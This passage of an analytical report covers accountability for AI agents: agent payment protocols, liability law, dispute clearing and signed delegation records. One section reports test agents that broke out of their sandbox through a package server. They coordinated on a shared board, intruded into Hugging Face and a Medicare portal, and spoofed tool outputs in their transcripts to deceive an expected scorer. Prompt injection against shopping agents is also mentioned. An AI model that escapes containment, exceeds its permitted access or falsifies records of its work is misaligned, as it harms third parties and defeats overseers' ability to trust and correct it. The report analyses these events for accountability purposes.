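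AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it requires ordinary software to make all these checks. One safeguard against duplicate purchases still depends on the agent, which must not present the same open mandate again unless a seller or provider has rejected the earlier attempt. A faulty agent could break this rule, and two sellers might each see a valid order. The credential provider is better placed to stop the second payment because it receives both requests. For repeated purchases, AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines a budget, and whoever checks the mandate must compare the running total with it. If the budget was €5,000, this check would stop the food company's purchasing agent from splitting a €9,800 order into two payments of €4,900.

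AP2 also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandate lasts an hour. A principal who changes their mind about a spending limit would be bound by the old limit for at most an hour, rather than throughout a negotiation lasting several days.

In a dispute, the parties can bring together both mandates and both receipts. An investigator checks the signatures and recomputes the codes that link each receipt to its mandate and the payment to the order. These checks show what each party approved, but AP2 leaves others to decide how long to keep the records, how to retrieve them and what they mean for liability.

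The signature may also be weaker evidence than it seems. AP2 lets a trusted agent provider sign for the user with the provider's own key. If the user later claims that the agent misunderstood, the evidence of what the user approved comes from the company that may be at fault.

### Visa's registry and tokens

Visa Intelligent Commerce gives the card network more control. Visa tells developers that a company must register its agent and get Visa's approval before the agent can make live purchases. The user adds a card, and the issuer may confirm the user's identity with a one-time code or through its banking app. Visa then gives the agent a token to use instead of the card number. The token is bound to that agent, so a thief could not simply type it into another shop's checkout.

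The user normally also sets up a passkey, a login key tied to their device, to approve purchase instructions. If this fails, the agent cannot create an instruction unless Visa has approved an exception. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that users can set dollar limits, restrict the kinds of seller, or ask to approve purchases as they happen. Visa's network enforces these limits, and nothing the agent says can change them.

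Registration makes attribution easier than it was for Amazon, which had to work out that a browser labelled as Chrome was Perplexity's. But Visa also lets an intermediary connect many smaller agent companies under the intermediary's identifier. Tracing a purchase to one of those companies then depends on the intermediary attaching the right reference to each request.

AP2 does not require a central registry, and it gives the seller a signed copy of the user's conditions. The two approaches can be combined. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a record of the user's authorisation that was developed with Google and is aligned with AP2. Mastercard plans to build this record into its own agent payments. Legal Context Protocol outlines a form of the record in which the issuer signs the user's identity, the user signs the conditions and the agent signs the purchase. The specification is still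 a draft.

### A pair of shoes in the wrong size

Suppose a runner who wears a women's size 9 authorises an agent to spend up to $200 on running shoes from any seller, and then goes to work. The agent buys a $190 pair in size 8, and the seller does not accept returns.

The limit worked, but it restricted only the price. The agent could not have bought a $250 pair or spent the rest of the runner's credit, so the most she could lose on this mandate was $200.

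The sample in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* is also for shoes, but it specifies the size. It authorises one model of sneaker in a women's 9, identified by its product code, from one named seller. The agent pays $199 under a $200 limit, and the signed order includes 30-day returns. The runner could not have used product codes, because she didn't know which shoes the agent would find, and different shops use different codes. Allowing "any seller" is a wildcard, which can permit purchases she didn't intend. AP2 allows developers to define new conditions, so they could add ones for shoe size and returns, but shops that use European sizes would need to agree on a conversion.

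There were two chances to catch the mistake before payment. If a user won't be present for a purchase, the agent must first repeat back what it expects to buy, and the runner might have noticed that the summary did not mention a size. The seller could also have asked her to confirm, which AP2 suggests for requests that don't identify a specific product. But a seller has little reason to interrupt a sale if it keeps the $190 either way.

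The signed record would prove that the runner allowed a purchase of up to $200, that the seller offered size 8 without returns, and that her agent accepted. It would not show whether she had told the agent her size. The agent writes the mandate after interpreting the user's request, and AP2 does not cover how it does so. Several different mistakes could therefore leave her with the same shoes:

| What went wrong | What the signed record shows | Who probably bears the loss |
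|---|---|---|
| The runner never gave a size | An order within her conditions | The runner |
| She gave her size, but the agent left it out of the mandate | An order within her conditions | The runner, unless she can recover it from the agent's provider |
| The mandate required size 9, but the seller accepted an order for size 8 | An order that broke her conditions | The seller, if the bank accepts the mandate as evidence |
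| The agent ordered size 9, but the seller sent size 8 | An order that differs from the delivered shoes | The seller, through an ordinary chargeback |

The record cannot show whether the runner made a mistake or the agent misread her request. Finding out would require the conversation between them, which the agent's provider probably holds. In either case, the seller can use the mandate to show that the runner agreed to the purchase.

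*When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, by the web-agent company TinyFish, reports that Visa holds cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", and that neither Visa nor Mastercard has a reason code for agents' mistakes. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* gives an example from the law firm Goodwin in which an agent books a flight on the right route and within budget, but the connection leaves only one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. The ticket is useless, but the airline sold what the agent asked for.

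AP2's original version apparently did more to settle who pays than the current one, which offers evidence but leaves liability to the payment networks. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, the original included an illustrative liability table that distinguished wrong choices the user had approved from those the user had not. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports the company's warning that the industry has largely failed to address disputes over agents' purchases. Chargebacks911 sells dispute services, so it has an interest in saying this, but the shoe purchase supports its point.

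If the runner bears the loss, the agent's provider pays nothing, even though it is best able to prevent the loss. In Shavell's model, the provider would then spend too little on making its agent ask about sizes, although it might spend something for fear of losing customers.

### Authorised agents in US and EU law

In the United States, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The runner gave her agent actual authority, so the purchase would almost certainly be authorised. An AI agent may not be a "person" under the rule, but then the natural reading is that she made the purchase herself, using the agent as a tool, much as the Ninth Circuit regarded Comet's users.

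Regulation E, which covers debit cards, is stricter towards people who delegate. A consumer who gives someone else the means to pay is generally liable for that person's payments, even those that exceed the consumer's instructions, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Regulators were thinking of something like lending a card to a relative. Applied literally to an agent, the rule could make the runner liable for a $250 purchase too. A signed limit would help her, because a credential provider that had received it should have refused the payment.

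The runner can still dispute the charge if the shoes never arrive or differ from the order. This gives her some protection if a dishonest shop uses prompt injection to make the agent buy from it, but her claim would be much weaker if the shop sent the overpriced shoes her agent had agreed to buy.

In the European Union, the second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with their payment provider. A signed open mandate would probably count. Payers can also get refunds for some card payments if they did not approve an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect, but a €190 charge under a €200 limit would not qualify. For online payments, EU rules normally require the payer's authentication to be linked to a specific amount and payee. An open mandate for any seller specifies neither, so banks may have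 to ask the user to approve the final order, which removes much of the benefit of letting an agent shop alone.

Consumer law helps the runner more than payment law does. A consumer who buys ordinary shoes online from an EU seller can withdraw from the contract for any reason within 14 days of delivery, even if the seller calls the sale final. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, and the buyer usually pays to send the shoes back. The same mistake could cost an American runner $190, less whatever she can resell the shoes for, and a European runner only the return postage. Businesses do not have this right, so if the food company's agent orders the wrong motor, whether the company can return it depends on the distributor's terms.

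### RAILS: an obligation for each task

None of these rules covers whether the agent did what its user wanted. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) proposes a clearing system for agents' work, which would decide whether an agent fulfilled its task, who was at fault if it did not, and what should happen to the money.

The parties first sign an obligation that sets out the task, the agents allowed to perform it, the conditions for success, the evidence required and the rules for settlement. The runner's obligation might require returnable women's size 9 running shoes for no more than $200. Afterwards, the agent and outside parties submit evidence, several verifiers assess it, and the system combines their verdicts. The system then issues a settlement instruction, which might release a fee or take $190 from collateral posted by the agent's provider.

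An agent can also pass on part of its task. Suppose the runner's agent asks a fitting service to work out her size from past orders, and the two sign a separate obligation. If the service wrongly gave her size as 8, the agent's provider would owe the runner under the first obligation and could recover the money from the service under the second. Builders and subcontractors divide responsibility similarly. The runner would not have to find or sue a fitting service she had never heard of.

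RAILS grades evidence because an agent at fault has every reason to describe its work favourably. The lowest class is the agent's own unsigned account, followed by its signed account. Above these are a statement by an outside witness and a receipt from a disinterested outside system, which RAILS does not rank against each other. Attestation by secure hardware comes next, and mathematical proof is highest. The obligation sets a minimum class, φ. In the standard method, verifier *i* has the voting weight

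*w*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ if all its evidence is at or above φ, and 0 otherwise,

where *W*ᵢ reflects the verifier's record of reliability. Suppose φ is an outside receipt. A program with a reliability of 0.7 compares the size on a payment processor's receipt with the obligation and finds a failure. A language model with a reliability of 0.9 reads the same receipt together with the agent's explanation and finds a success. The model's verdict counts for nothing because it relied partly on the agent's own account, so the failure stands.

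This method can also discard good evidence. Since RAILS does not rank witnesses against receipts, a witness statement does not meet a minimum set at "receipt". A verifier that consulted both a receipt and a witness statement would lose its vote, but could keep it by ignoring the witness. Verifiers would therefore have a reason to look at less evidence or conceal what they had looked at. Parties could avoid this by setting a lower minimum, but then the agent's signed account would also qualify.

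De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan prove that RAILS never issues a settlement based on evidence below the minimum, and they acknowledge that this follows directly from the definitions. The proof does not guarantee a correct verdict. It assumes that verifiers report their evidence honestly, and it does not show whether the parties signed the right obligation. For example, if the runner's obligation did not mention her size, the verdict from RAILS would be that the agent had succeeded.

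De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan match the amount of verification to a task's risk, because more verification costs more. A small, routine task gets one automatic check and immediate settlement without collateral. A high-risk task gets several verifiers, a human arbiter, full collateral and a longer wait before settlement becomes final. Until then, the payment system must be able to reverse the transfer. Card networks can already do this, but a system without reversals would have to hold the money in escrow.

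### Why a payment is easier to put right than a leak

A spending limit fixes the largest possible loss before anyone knows what the agent will do. If *M* is the limit and ρ is the share of the loss that the user expects to recover through a refund or chargeback, the expected loss from a bad purchase is at most

(1 − ρ)*M*.

With a $200 limit and a 60% recovery, the unrecovered loss is at most $80. A regulator or network can also use the limit to estimate how much money an agent's provider might need. A provider with 100,000 users, each with one $200 mandate, has a maximum exposure of $20 million. If 1% of purchases go wrong and the provider has to refund them in full, it pays at most $200,000. The $20 million figure still matters because one flaw in a model could affect all its users at once.

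Payments are easy to detect as well. Each charge appears on the user's statement with its amount, date and payee, and the network can identify the account to debit if it reverses the charge.

A leak has none of these advantages. When the food company's agent sends out the engineering drawings, no monthly statement shows it. The harm depends on who reads the drawings and how many copies they make, so nobody can cap it in advance, and no chargeback can reverse it.

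Even a successful payment can reveal the buyer's spending limit to the seller. In AP2's example of a purchase without the user present, the seller's payment processor receives the payment mandates, and a seller may act as its own processor. Such a seller could learn that the runner was willing to pay $200. It would be too late to raise the price of the $190 shoes, but the seller could keep the figure and use it to price her next pair, even if it refunded this one.

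## The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face and a Medicare portal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private code and data. Nobody had asked them to, so there was no mandate to check and no payment to reverse. OpenAI was the agents' developer, deployer and principal. On Shavell's analysis, it should be a good candidate for liability because it had money to pay for harm and controlled the systems the agents ran on.

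### The test and its safeguards

OpenAI described the events in a technical report published on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve secret data from a target program. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

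| Safeguard | State during the test | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment for each agent | On | Some agents took control of the machine underneath |
| No direct internet access, with software supplied by an internal package server | On | Agents got out through the package server |
| Separation between agents | Intended | Agents left one another messages on the same server |
| Filters against dangerous cyber activity | Off | Nothing blocked the attack on these grounds |
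| Instructions and automatic review used in OpenAI's products | Absent | No second model checked risky actions |
| Monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not yet extended to such tests | Nobody received a warning from it |
| Security monitoring of the network | On | It raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July |

OpenAI switched off the filters to measure everything the models could do, which left isolation as nearly the only preventive safeguard. It later reported its own results for safeguards that it sells. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also found that automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.

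### Two months of warnings

Many of the test's tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An agent that could not solve a task as intended had a reason to look for another way.

Similar behaviour had already appeared in training. On 8 May, an agent could not reach files its task depended on, so it tried to get online and failed. Others had succeeded by 26 May, and an internal team noticed around that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

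Heavy use by the agents then put the server out of action on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, and told the server's maker about the vulnerability on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed the next day, and agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance when they dealt with the first compromise.

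### From a message board to an attack

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did next. Two of the three work at METR, which tests AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

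On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. By the following afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

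Investigators with different records reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face had a log of about 17,600 actions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents already knew how to work out the secret data for their tasks but believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool this scorer.

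OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

That mistake matters for accountability. In the economic model, expecting a later review gives an injurer a reason to take care. These agents expected a review and responded by trying to falsify the evidence. At least 20% of those in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. DeBardeleben had warned that an agent with an interest in its own survival might hide its defects, but here the prospect of failing a test was enough to motivate concealment.

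### False results in the transcripts

Some of the tampering worked. A transcript records an agent's reasoning, the commands it issues to its tools and the results. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent appeared to run one command but a different one ran. In one test, an agent seemed to ask the computer to print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result.

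Of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they reviewed, 96 (about 7.4%) contained at least one false result. OpenAI had selected almost all of the transcripts because the agents had used the message board or shown signs of the intrusion, so the figure describes agents close to the attack, not the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The share of all results that were false is far smaller, because one false result is enough for a transcript to be counted. The 7.4% may still be too low for this group, because the automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the board.

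The false results that Wijk and colleagues found were all small tests and easy to spot. Agents also had to set up the substitution in steps that the transcript recorded. There is therefore little reason to doubt the main account of the intrusion, especially since Hugging Face's records independently support it. However, an agent that had perfected the method could have faked a legitimate solution, and a reviewer with only the transcript might have accepted it.

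OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This seems to conflict with the false results in the transcripts it handed over. Both could be true if the log accurately recorded what the tool returned and nobody altered it afterwards, but the tool's answer was false. A tamper-evident record reveals later changes, so it would not expose the false answer. An investigator would need evidence from a system the agent did not control. RAILS ranks an outside receipt above an agent's signed account for the same reason.

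The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the period, agreed the questions, and could redact anything not already public. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out deliberate deception. They acknowledge weighing the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators again, but they stand by their findings.

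### Who noticed, and how OpenAI was identified

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using a language model to sort its security alerts, and shut the agents out on 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not whose they were.

Hugging Face's investigators had first tried to analyse the attack log with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. The safeguards, a preventive measure, had hindered the effort to find out who was responsible for an attack by agents whose own safeguards were switched off.

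OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure. While investigating the alert, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account.

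Attribution thus depended on two companies comparing records. Hugging Face had traces of the source, and OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing there. The companies made the match because OpenAI investigated a later alert and shared its findings, which an operator that wanted to stay hidden could have withheld.

### Notice and the Medicare portal

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, and told the public the next day. It was much slower with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents had accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

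| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovers it | 20 July, after 9 days | August, after 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | 20 July, after 9 days | 10 September, after 84 days |
| Public disclosure or hearing | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Parliamentary hearing on 6 October, after 110 days |

The first date for Hugging Face is when agents obtained internal data from its production systems. For Medicare, somewhere between 10 and 40 days passed between discovery and notice.

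Notifying a victim early can help a company establish the facts, even if it may prefer to have them before it alarms a government. OpenAI had only preliminary evidence when it approached Hugging Face, and the reply helped establish what had happened. Early notice also lets the victim limit the damage by replacing credentials and preserving logs that it might otherwise delete. Hugging Face could do much of this without OpenAI because it had noticed the intrusion itself, but a victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion depends entirely on being told.

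Hugging Face might have benefited from an earlier warning. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used six exposed user tokens to reach its platform and created a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, and its report does not mention notifying Hugging Face at the time. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones.

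It is less clear whether OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, the public registry of Ruby software packages. OpenAI acknowledges that its agents used a malicious package in the RubyGems format against the company's own server on 13 July, but this alone does not show that they attacked the registry. To establish that, the registry's operators would need to match their records with OpenAI's, as Hugging Face did.

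### Repair without compensation

Hugging Face closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts its agents had created and began rebuilding its compromised systems. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It has since tightened network isolation and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning, aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes.

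None of this undoes the copying. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and placed some private data in public locations. Deleting a copy does not make this material secret again, and the same is true of the food company's engineering drawings.

Neither company's account mentions any payment to Hugging Face. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), said Hugging Face had indicated it would not take legal action. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw this complaint, and reports that its chief executive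 believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

Hugging Face may have good reasons not to sue a customer that cooperated, but its decision weakens deterrence, because the chance of being held liable can be close to zero even if everyone knows who caused the harm. If victims of agents tend to settle informally or take no action, Shavell's model implies that regulators should set stricter safety standards.

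### Lawsuits by others

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group relies on California's computer crime law, a state counterpart to the federal Act in Amazon's case against Perplexity.

The Ninth Circuit had decided that Comet's users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. In OpenAI's case, there was no such user. OpenAI might instead argue that its agents acted on their own, but Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a Californian law in force since January bars this defence. OpenAI will probably still deny LASST's allegation that it acted "knowingly", since it tried to keep its agents off the internet. The warnings in May and June may therefore become important,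 because staff had already seen agents get out.

LASST must also show that it has standing to sue, because it was not hacked itself. It relies on California's unfair competition law and says that it had to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other parties' systems without permission and requiring safer development practices. The order would be preventive and would not compensate Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Reports up to 3 October mention no ruling.

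Florida's case is less closely connected to the intrusion. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the suit accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) says the request was filed in Highlands County. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, published in October, covers the request but reports no decision.

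On 12 November, nonprofits filed a broader suit in California to freeze the development of advanced AI at five companies, including OpenAI (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Lawmakers have also proposed bills. So far, though, the clearest consequences for OpenAI have been self-imposed. For example, it announced a pause in training its latest models after cases involving US government websites became public.

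### Bad prevention, or failures that always get through?

One reading of these events is that OpenAI handled prevention badly and should fix that before anyone relies on accountability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI could have stopped the run on 27 June without any new technology. It could also have removed the tasks no model had ever solved, or kept the tests paused after 5 July until it understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

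Proactive assurance puts the burden of proof on the operator in advance, so OpenAI would have had to show that its isolation worked before it restarted the tests. This fits DeBardeleben's argument that liability does little unless it leads to controls before an agent acts. The approach also suits irreversible harm, such as the copying of private code.

The other reading is that some failures will get through however good the controls are. OpenAI found the first compromise, rebuilt the server and blocked the known weakness. The agents then found another weakness that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. Testing can only prove that a control stops the attacks someone has thought to try, so the controls might have passed an assurance test on 6 July.

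Numbers make this worse. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

If better safeguards make each agent's chance a hundred times smaller, the figure drops to about 2%, but after 50 such tests it rises to about 63%. These figures are illustrative, and agents running on the same model do not search independently. They may all overlook the same weakness or all find it. If they can communicate, an agent that finds a weakness can share it with the others.

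OpenAI's answer is to use several independent controls. Three layers that each fail 1% of the time would let through one attempt in a million if their failures were independent. In July the failures were not independent, because the package server that was supposed to keep agents off the internet also connected agents that were meant to be separate, so a flaw in that server could defeat both protections.

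The first reading explains the July attack better. An internal team had noticed agents getting online about six weeks earlier, and OpenAI still restarted the tests within two days of rebuilding the server. The second is more convincing as a forecast, since companies will keep testing capable models in large numbers and even a small failure rate will produce some intrusions. This doesn't excuse the missed warnings, but it means a company needs to arrange detection, notice and compensation before an agent escapes.

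The two readings also leave open who should be responsible for prevention. One way to decide is to look at what each party controlled. OpenAI decided how many agents to launch, which safeguards to remove and when to restart, and Hugging Face could influence none of this. Hugging Face controlled how its servers processed datasets uploaded by strangers, and it has since closed the weaknesses there. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The server's maker could repair its software once OpenAI had reported the vulnerabilities, and users could avoid leaving their credentials in public.

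An organisation that controls a system may not know about a particular danger to it. The Australian government could secure the Medicare portal against intruders in general, but only OpenAI could know that its agents had been there. Anyone with a duty to prevent harm should therefore also have a duty to tell others promptly when prevention has failed.

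## Identity and signed records that tie an action to a responsible party

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face had a record of the agents' actions but didn't know whose agents they were. A victim in that position needs to link the action to the agent that performed it, and the agent to the person or company responsible for it. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a legal proceeding has to join these two links, so a gap in either leaves the victim without a defendant.

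Many companies cannot reliably link actions to their own agents and those agents to a responsible party. *Survey Surfaces Raft of AI Agent Identity Management Challenges* reports that only 28% of organisations in a Cloud Security Alliance survey could reliably trace agents to a human or system across all their environments. The survey was run for Strata Identity, which sells identity software and so benefits from such a finding. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that more than two-thirds of organisations in another alliance survey, commissioned by Aembit, could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's.

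### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, and changing one character of an order produces a very different code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code, so a company that has kept only the code can later check whether a text is the original.

A digital signature, like the one on a payment mandate, lets anyone with the signer's public key check that the signer approved the exact text. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that others trust, that the key belongs to a particular agent or company.

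A log reveals tampering if each entry includes the hash of the one before it. If *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i* and H is the hash function, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

If someone edits entry 40 of 100, *h*₄₀ and every later hash up to *h*₁₀₀ change, so an outsider who recorded *h*₁₀₀ before the edit can detect it. Engineers call such a log append-only, although its owner can still rewrite the files and the hashes only let outsiders detect the change.

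Large logs often arrange their hashes in a tree, combining them in pairs until a single hash at the top covers all the entries. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one then takes about 20 hashes instead of the whole log. The log's operator periodically signs the top hash to create a checkpoint. Another party, called a witness, can also sign the checkpoint.

### One order, three companies

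These tools are harder to use when agents delegate work to one another. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every system in a chain, where agent A delegates to B and B to C, trace the authority back to the original human principal. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) propose signed records that would show who sent what in such a chain and who authorised each step.

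Suppose the food company (A) orders its motor from the distributor (B), and the distributor's sales agent asks a carrier's agent (C) to collect it. In Liu and Yu's design, the software that runs each agent holds the signing key, and the language model never has access to it. Whenever the agent sends something, this software hashes the exact text and signs a record containing the hash, the company's name, an expiry time, a reference to the record it follows from, and the record's distance from the start of the chain of records.

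A link between two companies needs a signature from each. Leaving out some technical labels, if *R*_A is A's record and *R*_B is B's, both companies sign

(H(*R*_A), *R*_B).

B's signature shows that it accepted the work, and A's shows that it authorised this particular link.

| Message | Who signs its record | Who signs the link to the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Order for the motor | A | Nobody, because the chain starts here |
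| Request to collect the motor | B | A and B |
| Confirmation of collection | C | B and C |

If the motor never arrives, anyone who has the messages, the records and the public keys can recompute the hashes and check the signatures. These checks show what each company sent, and that A authorised the link to B and B authorised the link to C. An investigator would also notice if somebody had removed B's record, because C's record gives C's distance from the start.

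The records don't show that A agreed to use this carrier. A signed only its link with B, so whether B was allowed to pass the job on depends on their contract. Each delegation is supposed to narrow the authority it passes on. For example, if A lets B spend €4,000, B should not let C spend €5,000. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services have no shared vocabulary for comparing such limits, so software cannot check this.

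The signatures also do not show that the messages were right. If B's agent follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a web page and sends the carrier to the wrong warehouse, B's software will sign that request like any other. The false results in the OpenAI agents' transcripts would have received valid signatures too. An investigator can use a signature to identify whom to ask, but needs other evidence to find out who was at fault.

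### A thief with B's key

In a simpler design, only the company receiving the work signs the link, and its record includes the hash of the previous company's record. This exposes edits as long as every key is safe. But someone who steals B's key can write a new record that names A's order as its origin. The thief can compute the hash from any copy of A's record, so the forgery passes verification and A appears to have authorised work it knew nothing about. When A must also sign, the forgery fails. Liu and Yu prove that forging a link to a company whose key is safe would require breaking the signature scheme or the hash function.

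The second signature protects A more than it protects C. The thief can use B's key to send the carrier a false request in B's name, and the carrier may sign the link in good faith. The thief could also pass B's genuine request to a second carrier, an accomplice, which collects the motor. Both signatures on that link would be valid, and the chain would lead back to A's real order. Liu and Yu suggest a signed limit on how many records may follow from one parent, but whoever checks the chain then has to keep count. If the thief also has A's key, no version of the design helps.

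B can revoke the stolen key once it notices the theft, but then somebody has to separate B's genuine records from the forged ones. The signer sets the time in a record, so a thief can backdate forgeries. An outside log makes backdating harder, because a record forged on Tuesday cannot be in a checkpoint that an independent witness signed on Monday.

Requiring two signatures also requires A's software to be online when B takes on the work, and the delegation fails if A doesn't answer. The added delay was small in Liu and Yu's test, where 30 tasks with a language model averaged 813 milliseconds with the two-signature records and 771 without any. The one-signature design averaged 826, so part of the difference is probably variation in the model's speed. All the services ran on one computer, so the test did not include delays between real companies.

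### A file that outsiders can check later

By the time a dispute reaches a court or an arbitrator, the distributor may have replaced its systems or gone out of business. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) proposes saving with each message a bundle of evidence that a reviewer can check without contacting anyone. In the paper's example, a general practitioner's agent refers a patient to a consultant, the consultant's agent orders an MRI scan, the laboratory's agent returns the result, and a claim goes to the insurer.

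| Evidence in the bundle | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's signature | Who wrote the message | Whether anyone logged or received it |
| Log proof and signed checkpoint | That the log contained the message | Whether the other side received it |
| Witness's signature | That a second key holder endorsed the checkpoint | Whether the witness is independent |
| Receiver's signed receipt | That the receiver says it accepted the message for processing | Whether it did the work |
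| Chain of authorisations | That the sender could act for someone else | Whether anyone completed the task |

A policy determines which checks are compulsory. Let *C*(*P*) be the checks that policy *P* requires. A bundle passes if all of them succeed, but it supports a particular claim only if

*N* ⊆ *C*(*P*),

where *N* is the set of checks that the claim needs. A bundle can therefore pass without supporting the claim that the laboratory received the order, because the policy never required a receipt. Whoever chooses the policy can influence the outcome, so the organisations need to agree on it before they have anything to argue about.

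Alshammari and Bahsi built a verifier and tested it on 1,200 valid bundles from 300 invented cases. It rejected all 17 defective examples in a separate set. In another test, they replaced the laboratory result cited in an insurance claim with an earlier result from the same examination. The earlier result was genuine and validly signed, but the verifier rejected it because the signed claim referred to the later one. A person comparing the documents might have missed the difference.

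The prototype's witness had its own key but ran inside the same process as the log, so one dishonest operator could have signed for both. In practice, the witness would have to belong to someone other than the log's operator.

Receipts matter because a log can be consistent and still omit an event. If the carrier never records the distributor's request, every hash in the carrier's log will still match. A signed receipt from the carrier lets the distributor prove that the carrier accepted the request, not only that the distributor wrote it.

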